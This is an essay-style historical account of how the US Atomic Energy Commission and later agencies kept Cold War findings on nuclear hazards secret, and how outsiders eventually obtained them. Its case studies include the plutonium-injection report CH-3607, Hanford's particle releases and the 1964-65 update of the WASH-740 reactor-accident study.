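# Declassification as late independent review of Cold War hazards

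## Who held the records of nuclear hazards, and how outsiders could obtain them

Declassification is the formal removal of legal secrecy that a government has imposed on information for national security reasons. During the Cold War, the United States government kept much of what it knew about the dangers of reactors, weapons plants and radiation from the public, classifying some records and leaving others unpublished. Scientists and historians with no stake in the programmes could not check what officials had known and done until some of this material became public, years or decades later. When they could do so, and how much they found, depended on which office held the records and which rule restricted access to them.

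### The Atomic Energy Commission and its overseer

Most of the records originated with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946. In January 1947 it took over the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that had built the first atomic bombs. Five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, set policy by majority vote. Their first priority was weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 added the duties of promoting the private use of nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

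Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, describes how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) subsidised and advertised the industry it also inspected, and tried to write safety rules that would not deter private investors. A finding that a reactor could do great harm was therefore useful to one part of the agency and unwelcome to another, and the same commissioners oversaw both.

The 1954 Act exempted the weapons plants from the licensing rules that private companies had to meet. The AEC promised to run its own reactors safely but reserved the right to depart from its standards when "overriding national security considerations" required it. Its director of regulation could advise on those reactors but had no jurisdiction over them.

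Very few of the people who did the AEC's work were its own employees. In 1952 it employed about 6,700 people and its contractors about 135,000, roughly twenty times as many; in 1969 the figures were about 7,200 and 125,000. General Electric ran the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State, DuPont ran Savannah River in South Carolina, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. Much of the country's expertise in reactors and radiation was in companies and universities that held AEC contracts, so even without secrecy it would have been hard to find a competent outsider to check the AEC's findings.

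Congress oversaw the AEC through a single body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee enforced this aggressively. By the early 1960s it also authorised the AEC's whole budget. The committee had strong formal powers, but it wanted nuclear power to grow, and when it quarrelled with the AEC it was often to complain that licensing and safety requirements were slowing the industry. Walker writes that when critics in the later 1960s blamed the committee for lax oversight, they drew it and the AEC closer together.

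### Three ways a record stayed closed

The strictest form of secrecy was Restricted Data, a category Congress wrote into the Atomic Energy Act. The 1954 version defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of "special nuclear material" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the AEC has declassified. Such information is "born classified". Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that anything fitting the definition is secret from the moment it exists, without anyone having to mark it or decide to classify it. The rule also applies to private work. In 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

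A person needed a security clearance to read Restricted Data, and the AEC could grant one only after determining that the access would not endanger national security. From 1955 companies could also apply for permits to use some of the data in civilian business, which gave firms that wanted to build reactors a way to obtain it. Only the AEC could declassify the data. The 1946 Act let it do so when publication would not "adversely affect" national security, and the 1954 Act relaxed the test, requiring only that publication pose no "undue risk". Neither law set an end date for the secrecy. The National Academies' *Basic Principles and Priorities for Change*, a chapter of a review of nuclear secrecy in the mid-1990s, points out that Restricted Data stays secret indefinitely unless someone acts.

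The definition does not mention hazards, but information about them could easily fall under it. A report on what had escaped from a plutonium plant might also contain production figures, in which case the whole document was closed.

Under executive order, by contrast, officials classify information on the president's authority, and must decide that a given piece of information needs protection. The armed services and most other agencies classified on this basis. An order of 1951 confined classification to matters of national security, according to *National Security and Governmental Prestige*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a presidential inquiry of 1994–95. The order of 1995 required readers to have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the information for official work. It also forbade officials to classify anything to conceal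 violations of law or prevent embarrassment. The National Academies found no such prohibition in the basic rules for Restricted Data, and recommended one.

Some documents were neither classified nor published. ACHRE found that officials at mid-century told participants in discussions of defence-related medical research to keep certain unclassified information from the press and public. In 1951 the Air Force's surgeon general sent out conclusions about whole-body radiation exposure with a note, which ACHRE quotes, that the information was not classified but "should not be given general publicity". Outsiders needed no clearance to read such a paper, but they had difficulty learning that it existed because the agency chose who received copies. Before the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, they also had little legal ground for demanding one.

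The amount of material in this last group is hard to estimate. In May 1955 the chairman of the AEC's medical advisers said that less than 5 percent of its medical programme was classified. Two months earlier George LeRoy, a medical school dean who advised the AEC on bomb tests, had told a Senate subcommittee that a "considerable amount of information" had not reached doctors and scientists "for one reason or another". ACHRE presents the two statements together. LeRoy's phrase does not make clear how much of this information was classified, but the low percentage is a poor guide to what outsiders could read.

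Secrecy reduced the number of people who could review hazard studies. The need-to-know rule gave access to people whose jobs required a document, and most of them worked on the programme. A scientist who doubted a study did not qualify to see it on that basis. If he did obtain a clearance, he could read the study but could not publish his opinion of it. He could speak freely about an unpublished but unclassified report, if he could get a copy.

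### Five ways a record came open

FOIA lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Requesters choose which documents to ask for, so in practice they must know or guess that a document exists. The agency makes the initial decision to release or withhold it, and a requester who is refused can sue. Several exemptions bear on nuclear hazards. One covers material classified under an executive order. Another covers information protected by a separate statute, such as the Atomic Energy Act. A third covers drafts and internal deliberations, so an agency can withhold an unfinished or unwelcome study even if it contains no state secrets.

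For some years a lawsuit to obtain classified papers had almost no chance of success, as a case about a nuclear hazard showed. In 1971 the AEC was preparing Cannikin, an underground nuclear test on Amchitka Island in Alaska. Representative Patsy Mink and more than thirty other members of Congress sued for nine documents that officials had written for the president about the test. All but three were classified Secret or Top Secret. An appeals court sided with the members in October 1971. According to ELR's *Mink v. EPA* (1971), a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, the court told the trial judge to examine the papers in private and separate what could be released from what could not. The U.S. Supreme Court's *EPA v. Mink* (1973) reversed that ruling, holding that Congress had not authorised judges to review whether documents were properly classified.

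By then the test was long over. According to counsel's argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, a separate suit by an environmental group had forced the release of parts of three of the documents. But on 6 November 1971 the justices refused to stop the test, and the AEC carried it out later that day.

Congress responded in 1974 by amending FOIA to let judges inspect classified records. Senator Edmund Muskie argued in the Congressional Record that courts should judge refusals to release such records afresh, by the same standard as any other refusal, with no special deference to their classification. The amendment gave requesters a real hearing, but they rarely won in the Supreme Court. *FOIA Supreme Court History* (1985), published in the government newsletter FOIA Update, reported that the government had won all but one of the nineteen FOIA cases the Court had decided.

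A leak happens without a request, so the agency has no chance to refuse beforehand. An insider picks the document, usually to make a point. He risks prosecution, and readers see what he wanted them to see. The government can try to stop a publisher. In 1979 it won a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. The article was the writer's own work rather than a leak, but the "born classified" rule still covered it. Quist notes that the government dropped the case after essentially the same information had appeared elsewhere.

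Congressional inquiry was the most powerful route in law, but it was narrow in practice. The AEC could not properly refuse the Joint Committee, which decided what to ask for and what to make public. Other members of Congress had no comparable standing, so Mink and her colleagues had to sue as private citizens. Investigators also depend on what an agency manages to find. In late 1993 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported thirteen once-secret deliberate releases of radiation into the environment. The Defense and Energy departments then searched further and, by ACHRE's account, reported far more.

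An agency can also open its own files, choosing what to release and what to withhold. The Department of Energy (DOE), which took over the weapons complex in 1977 together with most of the AEC's records, uses classification guides that list in detail which facts are secret. Every two years an expert panel considers proposals to remove items from these lists, according to the Department of Energy's *Analysis of Declassification Efforts* (1996). Even after a fact is removed, someone still has to check each document containing it for other secrets before it can be released. The department estimated its backlog at 280 million pages, and the National Academies estimated that reviewing them by the usual methods would take almost 9,000 person-years.

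Information about the military use of nuclear weapons can move into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite its name, this information is still secret, and DOE can release it only with the Defense Department's agreement. In the mid-1990s, DOE had published the explosive yields of tests before 1962 but not of later ones, because the two departments could not agree.

The remaining route is a commission with a mandate to see the files, of which ACHRE is the main example here. Its members could ask for all the records on a subject, whereas a FOIA requester has to name the records, and they could press for declassification. They still depended on the agencies to have kept the records and to search for them. ACHRE's *The Records of Our Past* says that the committee's ability to review CIA files directly was limited, and that the files of the AEC's Intelligence Division, which probably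 covered deliberate releases, had undergone a "purge" in the 1970s and as late as 1989.

### Independent review and disclosure lag

Independent review here means the examination of a hazard by people who neither ran the programme nor depended on it, who have access to the evidence, and who are free to publish. While the AEC existed, it was difficult to meet all these conditions at once. The Joint Committee had access but shared the AEC's ambitions. Contractors' scientists had the knowledge but depended on the agency for funding, while a university physicist without a clearance was free to publish but had not seen the evidence. The problem continued after the AEC was abolished. In its summary of ACHRE's 1995 findings, the American Institute of Physics reported that agencies were still often responsible for their own oversight, and that environmental impact statements for classified projects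 were closed to public scrutiny.

Walker's book is a borderline case of independent review. He had complete access to the documents and, by his account, no restrictions on his conclusions, but he wrote it as a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work.

Disclosure lag is the time between an event or finding and the public release of the record that shows it. For example, a Defense Department committee on medical sciences met at the Pentagon on 23 May 1950, and ACHRE's copy of the transcript, which had been classified Confidential, has a declassification stamp from 1994. If the public could first read it that year, the lag is forty-four years. The lag should be measured to the release of the document itself, because the rules can change much earlier. In the 1990s, DOE adopted a policy that all information on environmental, safety and health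 effects was unclassified in principle. The National Academies observed that much of this information remained unavailable because it was in documents that also contained real secrets and had not yet been reviewed.

### Timeline, 1947–1995

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1947 | The AEC takes over the Manhattan Project |
| 1951 | An executive order confines classification under presidential authority to national security |
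| 1954 | The new Atomic Energy Act makes the AEC both promoter and regulator of civilian nuclear power |
| 1957 | The AEC publishes WASH-740, its study of the worst consequences of a reactor accident |
| 1964–65 | The AEC prepares an update of WASH-740 and does not publish it |
| 1966 | Congress passes the Freedom of Information Act |
| 1971 | The AEC carries out the Cannikin test while the suit over its documents is pending |
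| 1973 | The Supreme Court decides *EPA v. Mink*; the AEC releases the WASH-740 update |
| 1974 | Congress lets judges inspect classified records in FOIA cases |
| 1975 | The AEC ends; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes over regulation, and a research agency takes the weapons work |
| 1977 | The Department of Energy replaces that research agency |
| 1993 | The Department of Energy announces its Openness Initiative |
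| 1994–95 | ACHRE investigates radiation experiments and deliberate releases |
| 1995 | A new executive order requires the declassification of historically valuable records after 25 years, but does not cover Restricted Data |

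## Why findings about hazards were kept secret

AEC officials said publicly that secrecy should go no further than national security required. ACHRE's *Conclusion* to its chapter on secrecy, which draws on internal memoranda that agencies had recently opened, says officials also privately cited public relations and legal liability as grounds for withholding information. Four motives recur in the memoranda: protecting information about weapons, avoiding lawsuits, preserving public support for the weapons programme, and keeping people working at its plants. Officials often had several of these in mind at once, so it is hard to say how much secrecy any one of them caused.

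### Prestige as an official ground for secrecy

The practice was older than the AEC. Under Army rules of 1936, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine's *Improving the Presumptive Disability Decision-Making Process for Veterans* (2008), officers were to mark a document Confidential if its release, "although not endangering our national security", might harm the interests or prestige of the nation, a person or a government activity. They could mark it Secret if the injury to prestige would be serious. The Manhattan Project's security manual of 1945 followed these rules, so it allowed an officer in 1946 to classify a medical paper because it would embarrass the Army.

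Officials also had a more open policy to choose from. In November 1945 a committee chaired by the Caltech scientist Richard Tolman recommended that the head of the Manhattan Project immediately release "all reports on medical research and all health studies", except those containing information that was secret for separate military reasons. The committee thought secrecy was justified only if war was likely within five or ten years. The AEC inherited both this policy and the Army's. According to ACHRE's account, reprinted by the Institute of Medicine, biomedical officials advocated openness in public but practised the Army's policy in secret.

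### A report on two plutonium injections

The AEC had to choose between the two policies almost at once, over report CH-3607. Doctors working for the Manhattan Project had injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn where it went in the body and how fast the body got rid of it. CH-3607 gave the results for two patients in Chicago, including autopsy findings. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* traces what happened to the report.

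In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's deputy medical director, recommended declassifying the report. He thought it disclosed nothing beyond what the declassification guide then allowed.

On 28 February 1947 an AEC declassification officer decided against releasing CH-3607, calling it "the most dangerous" of the documents under review. The officer objected that the report identified where the experiments had taken place and that its "coldly scientific manner" would make a very poor impression on the public. The officer thought the doctors had probably obtained consent, but the report did not record any, and without the right paperwork the experimenters and the government were open to "a devastating lawsuit".

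Major B. M. Brundage, chief of the AEC's Medical Division, agreed with the public relations staff on 19 March. He cited the "medical legal aspects" of giving people plutonium, and argued that nobody outside the AEC needed the paper because they couldn't get plutonium for experiments. He assumed that the only use for such a report was to repeat the work, but a doctor might equally have wanted to judge whether anyone should have done it.

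Brundage also held back two papers on human exposure to uranium, both chapters of a planned public history of the project's research. Two days later a declassification officer confirmed that decision, because the papers involved experiments on humans and might be "prejudicial to the best interests of the Atomic Energy Commission". The officer hoped someone would soon announce a definite policy. On 31 March the AEC reclassified CH-3607 as "Restricted", which was the lowest of the Army's three grades and a different category from Restricted Data.

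### The memorandum of April 1947

Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Army Corps of Engineers set out the policy on 17 April 1947 in a memorandum headed "Medical Experiments on Humans", which he sent to H. A. Fidler, who handled declassification for the AEC. Haywood instructed that officials should release no document that referred to experiments with humans and "might have adverse effects on public opinion or result in ...", in the wording the Institute of Medicine reprints. He wanted such documents classified Secret, two grades above the label CH-3607 had just received.

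ACHRE's *Footnotes* to the chapter record a disagreement over what the memorandum covered. In May, Fidler noted that the declassification staff were counting routine checks on plant workers and accidental exposures as human experiments. That interpretation would have made ordinary health monitoring at the weapons plants as secret as the plutonium injections. Colonel Cooney, one of the two men whose objections Brundage had cited, said that only experiments in which someone had deliberately put material into a person's body needed to be secret.

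The memorandum stayed classified for about forty-seven years. According to the Institute of Medicine's reprint, the documents on this secret review were released in 1994, and ACHRE's reference number for its copy appears to contain the date 10 May 1994. The exact day of declassification is uncertain.

CH-3607 came up again in July 1947, when Hoylande Young, the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, asked about releasing it. She reported that the directors of Argonne's biology and health divisions, one of whom had helped write the report, did not believe its release would be "prejudicial to the national interests". The AEC still refused, on the ground that the report described an experiment in which doctors had given the material for no therapeutic purpose.

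By then the AEC had begun to set conditions for future experiments. In April 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that any experiment on a patient have some chance of a therapeutic effect, and that at least two doctors certify in writing that the patient understood and was willing. ACHRE found that the AEC used conditions of this kind to decide which older secret experiments it could declassify. None of the seventeen plutonium injections carried out before Wilson set these conditions had met them. The AEC could publish reports on experiments that had respected the patients but kept the others secret, so outside doctors could not examine the experiments that most needed review.

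Secrecy also prevented independent scientists from checking the data behind safety rules. In 1950 Wright Langham of Los Alamos and doctors at the University of Rochester wrote a report on the plutonium injections, and its data became the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures. Shields Warren, head of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, approved it as Confidential, with limited circulation. The public could not obtain it until 1971, when officials downgraded it to "Official Use Only", a marking that permitted disclosure to someone who asked.

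### Lawsuits and the Insurance Branch

The AEC expected claims from its own workers as well as from patients. In the late 1940s its declassification officers sent medical papers to the public relations staff and to the Insurance Branch, which considered whether publication would encourage claims. ACHRE found such reviews dating from as late as April 1949.

The Insurance Branch did not object to everything. In February 1948 it thought that a paper on the biochemical effects of radiation and metals "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, but it could not predict that publication would unjustifiably harm the AEC. It still urged the declassification officer to consult Albert Holland, the AEC's medical adviser, because he was dealing with claims over similar exposures.

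In December 1948 the branch reviewed a document by an author named Knowlton. It may have been the study of falling white-cell counts in people exposed to gamma rays over many months that *Further Study of Hematological Changes in Humans Chronically Exposed to Low Level* (Carter and Worman, 1953) attributes to a Knowlton. The 1953 report followed ten Los Alamos workers for four and a half years and found a significant fall in lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, compared with less exposed colleagues, although the men's general health was good. The Commerce Department sold copies, so by 1953 anyone could buy a report finding that low-level exposure had altered workers' blood, whatever the legal reviewers had stopped in the late 1940s.

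The number of papers the reviewers stopped is unknown. When the Department of Energy searched on ACHRE's behalf for the records of the Insurance and Declassification Branches, it found only fragments.

Ranchers in Nevada sued over the deaths of their sheep, which they blamed on fallout, and lost after the AEC denied that radiation had killed any. A House subcommittee later concluded that the AEC had suppressed evidence at the trial. The trial judge then ruled that the AEC had done so fraudulently, but an appeals court overturned his ruling. According to ACHRE, the case was still controversial in the 1990s.

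### Public support for weapons tests

Concern for public opinion is clearest in the records of Project Sunshine, an AEC study of strontium-90, a radioactive product of bomb explosions that collects in bone. In 1953 its planners wanted twelve samples of human bone and teeth from each of six places, including England, Japan and Boston. To get specimens from South America, the director of the AEC's biology division wrote to the Rockefeller Foundation with a cover story for its staff to use. The project also collected the bones of stillborn infants. Those involved reasoned that they were not actively deceiving anyone, because what they said was partly true.

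ACHRE found that officials had expressly considered public relations when they decided to keep the tissue sampling secret. It had more difficulty finding a security reason in documents from the time, and surviving participants struggled to reconstruct one in 1995. The secrecy was fairly short, as the AEC began declassifying the project in the mid-1950s and Columbia University scientists published measurements of strontium-90 in people in *Science* in February 1957.

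Two scientists who had worked for the AEC later disagreed about the purpose of the fallout research. William Neuman, who directed the University of Rochester's Atomic Energy Project, wrote in 1973 that the Eisenhower administration had instructed the AEC to "provide the basis for public acceptance" of weapons tests, and that this had nearly torn the biology division apart. Laurence Kulp of the Columbia group told ACHRE in 1995 that the research had clear scientific goals and that its results had supplied the scientific basis for the treaty banning atmospheric tests. Both men gave their accounts long after the event, and an agency can do sound research that it also hopes will reassure people.

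Some of what the AEC told the public fits none of the four motives well. In April 1953 its Argonne laboratory wrote to a private citizen, "We do not conduct experiments on human beings." ACHRE could not work out why the AEC's headquarters issued similar denials while its Isotopes Division publicly advertised the success of research on human subjects.

### Workers at the weapons plants

In September 1947 Holland, then acting medical adviser, proposed rules to the AEC's classification board for grading medical documents. Any document that stated or referred to known medical or public health hazards would be Confidential. Under the proposal, a medical paper could be unclassified only if it did not directly concern such hazards and would not cause "mass hysteria on the part of employees or the public" or bring adverse claims against the AEC or its contractors.

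In December 1989 the majority staff of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, chaired by John Glenn, released a study of what officials had known about the dangers to weapons workers but not told them. The study focused on 1947 to 1954 and used previously secret documents. According to *U.S. Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards*, a Harvard Crimson news story on the study, the main concern was plutonium particles escaping from the Hanford works through corroded ducts in the stacks of two chemical separation plants.

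Herbert Parker, who ran Hanford's radiation monitoring for General Electric, reported in March 1948 that the two plants were releasing an average of about 7.4 billion particles a month. He identified the "critical hazard" as particles that people inhaled and retained in their lungs, where they could cause radiation damage. An estimate from the time suggested that a worker might inhale about sixteen radioactive particles a month. The Senate staff calculated that in a year this could amount to more than twice the Energy Department's 1989 lifetime limit for plutonium in a worker's lungs. Because the comparison uses a later standard, it is better evidence of the danger than of what anyone knew in 1948, but Parker's own words show that he knew the risk was serious.

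An AEC advisory committee discussed the releases in October 1948 and decided not to recommend closing Hanford temporarily. It said there was "no scientific evidence" that operating for another six weeks, with vigorous efforts to control the particles, would be an unwarranted hazard. Those efforts apparently did not fully succeed. The Senate staff noted that the United States had few nuclear weapons at the time and that officials felt they had to keep producing plutonium.

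Two months later the manager at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee proposed that the AEC tell departing workers if they had exceeded its daily exposure limits, and provide medical help if they later developed a radiation-related illness. The advisory committee rejected this and recommended instead using the exit interview to tell each worker about "the care that the AEC utilizes in protecting each employee".

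The committee's motive has to be inferred. It may have feared claims, since the manager had linked the warning to medical help. It may also have feared that news of overexposed workers would put off employees and recruits when the AEC was expanding production quickly. ACHRE found that one reason officials gave for deception elsewhere in the programme was that they did not want to alarm exposed workers.

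### How far national security explains the secrecy

These officials were in an arms race with the Soviet Union, and some information about hazards was also information about weapons. ACHRE accepted that some secrecy was merited in many cases. Hanford's emission figures are a plausible example. A rival who knew how much radioactive material left the plant's stacks might have estimated how much plutonium it made, and from that how few bombs the United States had. That is a good reason to withhold emission figures, but a poor one for not telling a departing worker that he had exceeded a daily limit, since one man's dose reveals almost nothing about a plant's output. ACHRE makes a similar distinction for weapons tests, where officials may need to hide a weapon's design or purpose but need not hide the danger to people living nearby.

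Officials cited real security concerns over some medical papers. At an October 1947 meeting, the AEC's biology and medicine advisers heard that AEC staff did not declassify papers that gave nuclear constants for heavy elements or cited secret technical reports. Wilson told them that physics in medical papers often caused delays, and hoped the restrictions would ease. Deliberate releases of radiation, such as the 1949 Green Run at Hanford, were also often closely linked to weapons secrets.

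In other cases, secrecy was meant both to protect security and to avoid embarrassment. In February 1955 Willard Libby, the AEC's acting chairman, wrote to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about a planned survey of radioactivity in the Pacific after a hydrogen bomb test. He explained that the results would be Restricted Data because they could reveal weapons information. The survey itself contained no Restricted Data, but the AEC had classified it Secret, partly to avoid reviving Japanese fears of contaminated fish and partly because unfriendly interests could use news of bomb debris near Formosa (Taiwan) to embarrass the United States.

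Security does not explain why CH-3607 was withheld. Friedell thought the report met the declassification guide, Argonne's scientists saw no harm to the nation in releasing it, and the AEC gave other reasons for its refusal. The recorded reason for withholding the uranium papers was the AEC's own interests, and the security case for hiding Project Sunshine's tissue collection is weak. These examples may not be typical, because ACHRE was investigating experiments on people and deliberate releases of radiation, and a memorandum recording an official's fear of a lawsuit is more striking than a routine note that a paper contains production data. The examples show that officials withheld some findings without a security reason, but not how often they did so.

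A subtler defence is that public opinion was a matter of national security. If voters had turned against weapons tests or plutonium production, the country might have lost weapons it needed. ACHRE thought it possible that some officials reasoned this way. But the argument would justify hiding almost any serious fault in a weapons programme, and it becomes stronger as the fault becomes more serious. Nor did officials put the argument to the public, since they kept secret some of the principles they used to decide what to withhold.

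Neither defence explains why the secrecy lasted so long. The Tolman Committee had thought in terms of years, but ACHRE found that officials with a good initial reason for secrecy often gave little thought to when it would expire. In the early 1970s, officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the 1940s plutonium injections. The 1951 executive order limited classification to national security, but it did not necessarily forbid older practices based on a separate statute.

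### Why insiders could seldom overturn a label

Some people inside the system objected to the secrecy. Friedell and Young questioned the secrecy of CH-3607. In February 1948 Harold Hodge, chief pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, went through a withheld chapter section by section for the AEC's information staff. He argued that none of it was human experimentation, unless measuring a man's height counted as an experiment. Robert Stone of the University of California Medical School took up the declassification of medical papers directly with Wilson, who had written to him on the subject in August 1947. Stone wrote to Wilson on 18 September, the biology and medicine advisers heard the letter on 11 October, and Wilson replied on 5 November.

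These objectors were experts in the science, but the AEC's decisions often depended on concerns about lawsuits and publicity. Young could report that release would not harm the nation, but a pharmacologist had no special authority on how a jury or a newspaper would react, and the AEC had insurance and public relations staff to advise it on that.

Objectors also had trouble finding out what the rules were, and a scientist's paper could fail review under rules that nobody had shown him. The Tolman Committee had advised against distributing the whole declassification guide widely, so that staff would see only the parts they needed. The government did not declassify the first three guides, from 1946, 1948 and 1950, until 1995. The AEC's 1947 requirements for research on patients apparently reached few of its own researchers, according to ACHRE, although the AEC relied on such requirements to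 keep some experiments secret.

Publishing Restricted Data without permission was a crime under the Atomic Energy Act, and disclosing it in the course of espionage could carry the death penalty. Even an author who was sure that his paper was harmless risked prosecution if he published it and the AEC disagreed.

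## The reactor accident study of 1964-65 and its release in 1973

The AEC could keep a hazard study from the public without classifying it. In 1964 and 1965, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC the damage that the worst accident at a large civilian power reactor could cause. The AEC told Congress only that the damage might be "substantially more" than an earlier study had shown, denied to an outsider that a new report existed, and did not release the papers until 1973. Two historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have reconstructed the episode from the agency's files, first Walker and later Wellock (2021) in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

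### The 1957 study and the cap on liability

Brookhaven wrote the earlier study, WASH-740, in 1957, while Congress was considering a law on insurance for reactor accidents. WASH-740 assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), a newsletter opposed to nuclear power, the study placed the reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city. In the worst case, the reactor suddenly lost its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the containment, the sealed building meant to hold in radioactivity, failed. WASH-740 calculated that this could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

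The AEC polled experts on how likely such an accident was. They thought the chance was "exceedingly low", about one in a million per reactor per year, but the AEC admitted that nobody knew the exact figure.

Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act with little debate. The Act added $500 million of government indemnity to the roughly $60 million of cover that private insurers offered, and charged plant owners an annual fee. If damage exceeded $560 million, victims would have to ask Congress for the rest. This $560 million would have paid for about 8 percent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. The Act applied to plants that the AEC licensed before 1 August 1967. Reactor manufacturers told their customers that it was indispensable.

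WASH-740 was public, and opponents of nuclear power quoted it for years. Time magazine described it as a problem of the AEC's "own making". Dixy Lee Ray, a later AEC chairman, called it an "albatross around our necks".

The AEC agreed to update the study almost casually. In 1963 the Jersey Central Power and Light Company asked whether Price-Anderson would cover its Oyster Creek plant if construction ran past the law's deadline. The AEC proposed an amendment to make clear that it would, and supporters of the coal industry objected. Representative John Saylor, from a coal-mining part of Pennsylvania, asked why taxpayers should insure plants that the AEC called safe. At a hearing on the amendment, Commissioner James Ramey answered "Yes, sir" when Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee asked whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven study before it sought a longer extension.

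### Brookhaven's worst case

Kenneth Downes, the mechanical engineer who had directed the 1957 study, led ten scientists in updating it. Clifford Beck, a physicist and the AEC's deputy director of regulation, headed the steering committee of AEC officials that supervised them. At the committee's first meeting, in August 1964, members wanted a report that was neither so pessimistic that it damaged public acceptance of nuclear power nor so mild that it looked like a "white-wash". Some expected better results than in 1957, because engineers had gained experience and added safety equipment. But reactors had also grown (Oyster Creek was to produce 515 megawatts of electricity), and larger reactors contain more radioactive material that could escape.

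Downes's team declined to estimate the probability of an accident, saying they lacked the expertise and reliable data. They also assumed that safety equipment would give no protection. Downes understood his assignment as finding the most pessimistic accident "that cannot be shown false". He described such an accident to the steering committee on 16 December 1964. In his scenario, the core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor melts and drops to the bottom of its pressure vessel, where the temperature passes 800 degrees centigrade within three hours. The safety equipment does not work, and a large hole opens in the containment. Radioactivity could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

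The same approach produced an estimate of up to 45,000 deaths. Brookhaven soon decided to leave out deaths and injuries because the figures were so uncertain and would provoke a highly emotional reaction. The 45,000 figure, which later became famous, was therefore a working estimate that the scientists had dropped, although Nuclear Monitor presents it as a finding of the completed study. Brookhaven planned to publish a separate technical document with estimates that an accident could contaminate 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres and cause $17 billion in damage.

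The estimated death toll was thirteen times the one in WASH-740, but the estimated cost was less than two and a half times as high. In December the Brookhaven scientists had spoken of consequences forty to a hundred times worse. Walker does not reconcile these numbers, and anyone who quotes one of them as the result of the update should know how widely they differ.

Officials in the AEC's reactor development division wanted milder assumptions. One of them, Stanley Szawlewicz, proposed studying "reasonable accidents that are still considered incredible by most standards". William Cottrell, who coordinated nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, complained that Brookhaven had ignored Oak Ridge experiments that would lower the estimate of how much radioactivity would escape from a damaged reactor. Downes answered that the mitigating factors people suggested to him were unproven, insignificant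 or liable to fail. David Okrent, who represented the AEC's advisory committee of reactor safety experts, thought his colleagues on the steering committee "secretly hope some other group will supply optimistic probabilities".

The AEC wanted Congress to extend the Price-Anderson Act, so it could not ask for a mild result. If the containment always worked, little radioactivity would leave the plant and nobody would need federal insurance. The AEC had to describe an accident bad enough to justify the insurance while assuring the public that reactors were safe enough to build near cities.

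### The one-in-500 estimate

Beck hoped that a low probability of an accident would offset its alarming consequences, but he had little earlier work to draw on. General Electric had tried to calculate the chance of a disaster at Hanford in 1953 and found within eight months that it could not do so realistically. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), an NRC booklet, reports that the company's statisticians did not know the reactors and its engineers did not know the statistics.

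For the update, Beck turned to the Planning Research Corporation, a firm that was developing methods of judging probability for other AEC projects. The firm had records covering 1,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) in the United States. It concluded from these with 95 percent certainty that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor-year.

Walker reports this result without the working, but a standard calculation for events that have never happened gives the same answer. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is p per reactor-year. The chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,500 times, which for small p is very nearly e^(−1,500p). The 95 percent limit is the value of p at which so clean a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

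e^(−1,500p) = 0.05, so 1,500p ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/1,500 = 1/500.

A higher p would make the clean record even less likely. The calculation does not show that p is anywhere near 1 in 500. The firm believed the real chance was smaller but could not say by how much, because there had been so few years of operation.

This was a poor basis for reassurance. As Wellock points out, 1 in 500 would allow two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors, and by the early 1970s the AEC was predicting that the country would have that many by 2000. The firm wrote that a probability as high as its limit would raise "serious reservations about the safety of nuclear reactors". Operating experience could lower the limit only slowly. By the same formula, showing that the chance was below one in a million would take about three million reactor-years without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years for 1,000 reactors.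 The 1,500 reactor-years came from plants of various types, so the limit of 1 in 500 applied to the large new reactors only if they were as reliable as the existing ones.

A second estimate, based on expert judgement, failure records and diagrams of reactor systems, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. Even the highest figure is 200,000 times lower than the other method's limit, and the AEC's regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

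### From a draft report to a two-page letter

By late January 1965 Brookhaven had drafted a summary for publication that contained no damage figures. It said there was no reason to expect less damage than WASH-740 had estimated and that the damage could "conceivably" be substantially greater. Walker calls this "understated to the point of being misleading".

Beck wrote a companion section on probability. He thought a severe accident very unlikely, but he reported hundreds of minor incidents at plants in the previous seven years. Some involved cracked or corroded parts, including pressure vessels and control rods, and he warned that these incidents might have led to a serious accident.

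He sent both drafts to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association. Its chairman, Harold Vann, asked whether the results meant that companies should stop building reactors. Downes said no, but that the results showed "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards". The committee suggested reducing the study to a few bland phrases. Beck thought that impossible because too many people knew about the work. At a meeting of the American Nuclear Society in February, many delegates wanted the AEC to abandon the report, since critics had quoted WASH-740 out of context.

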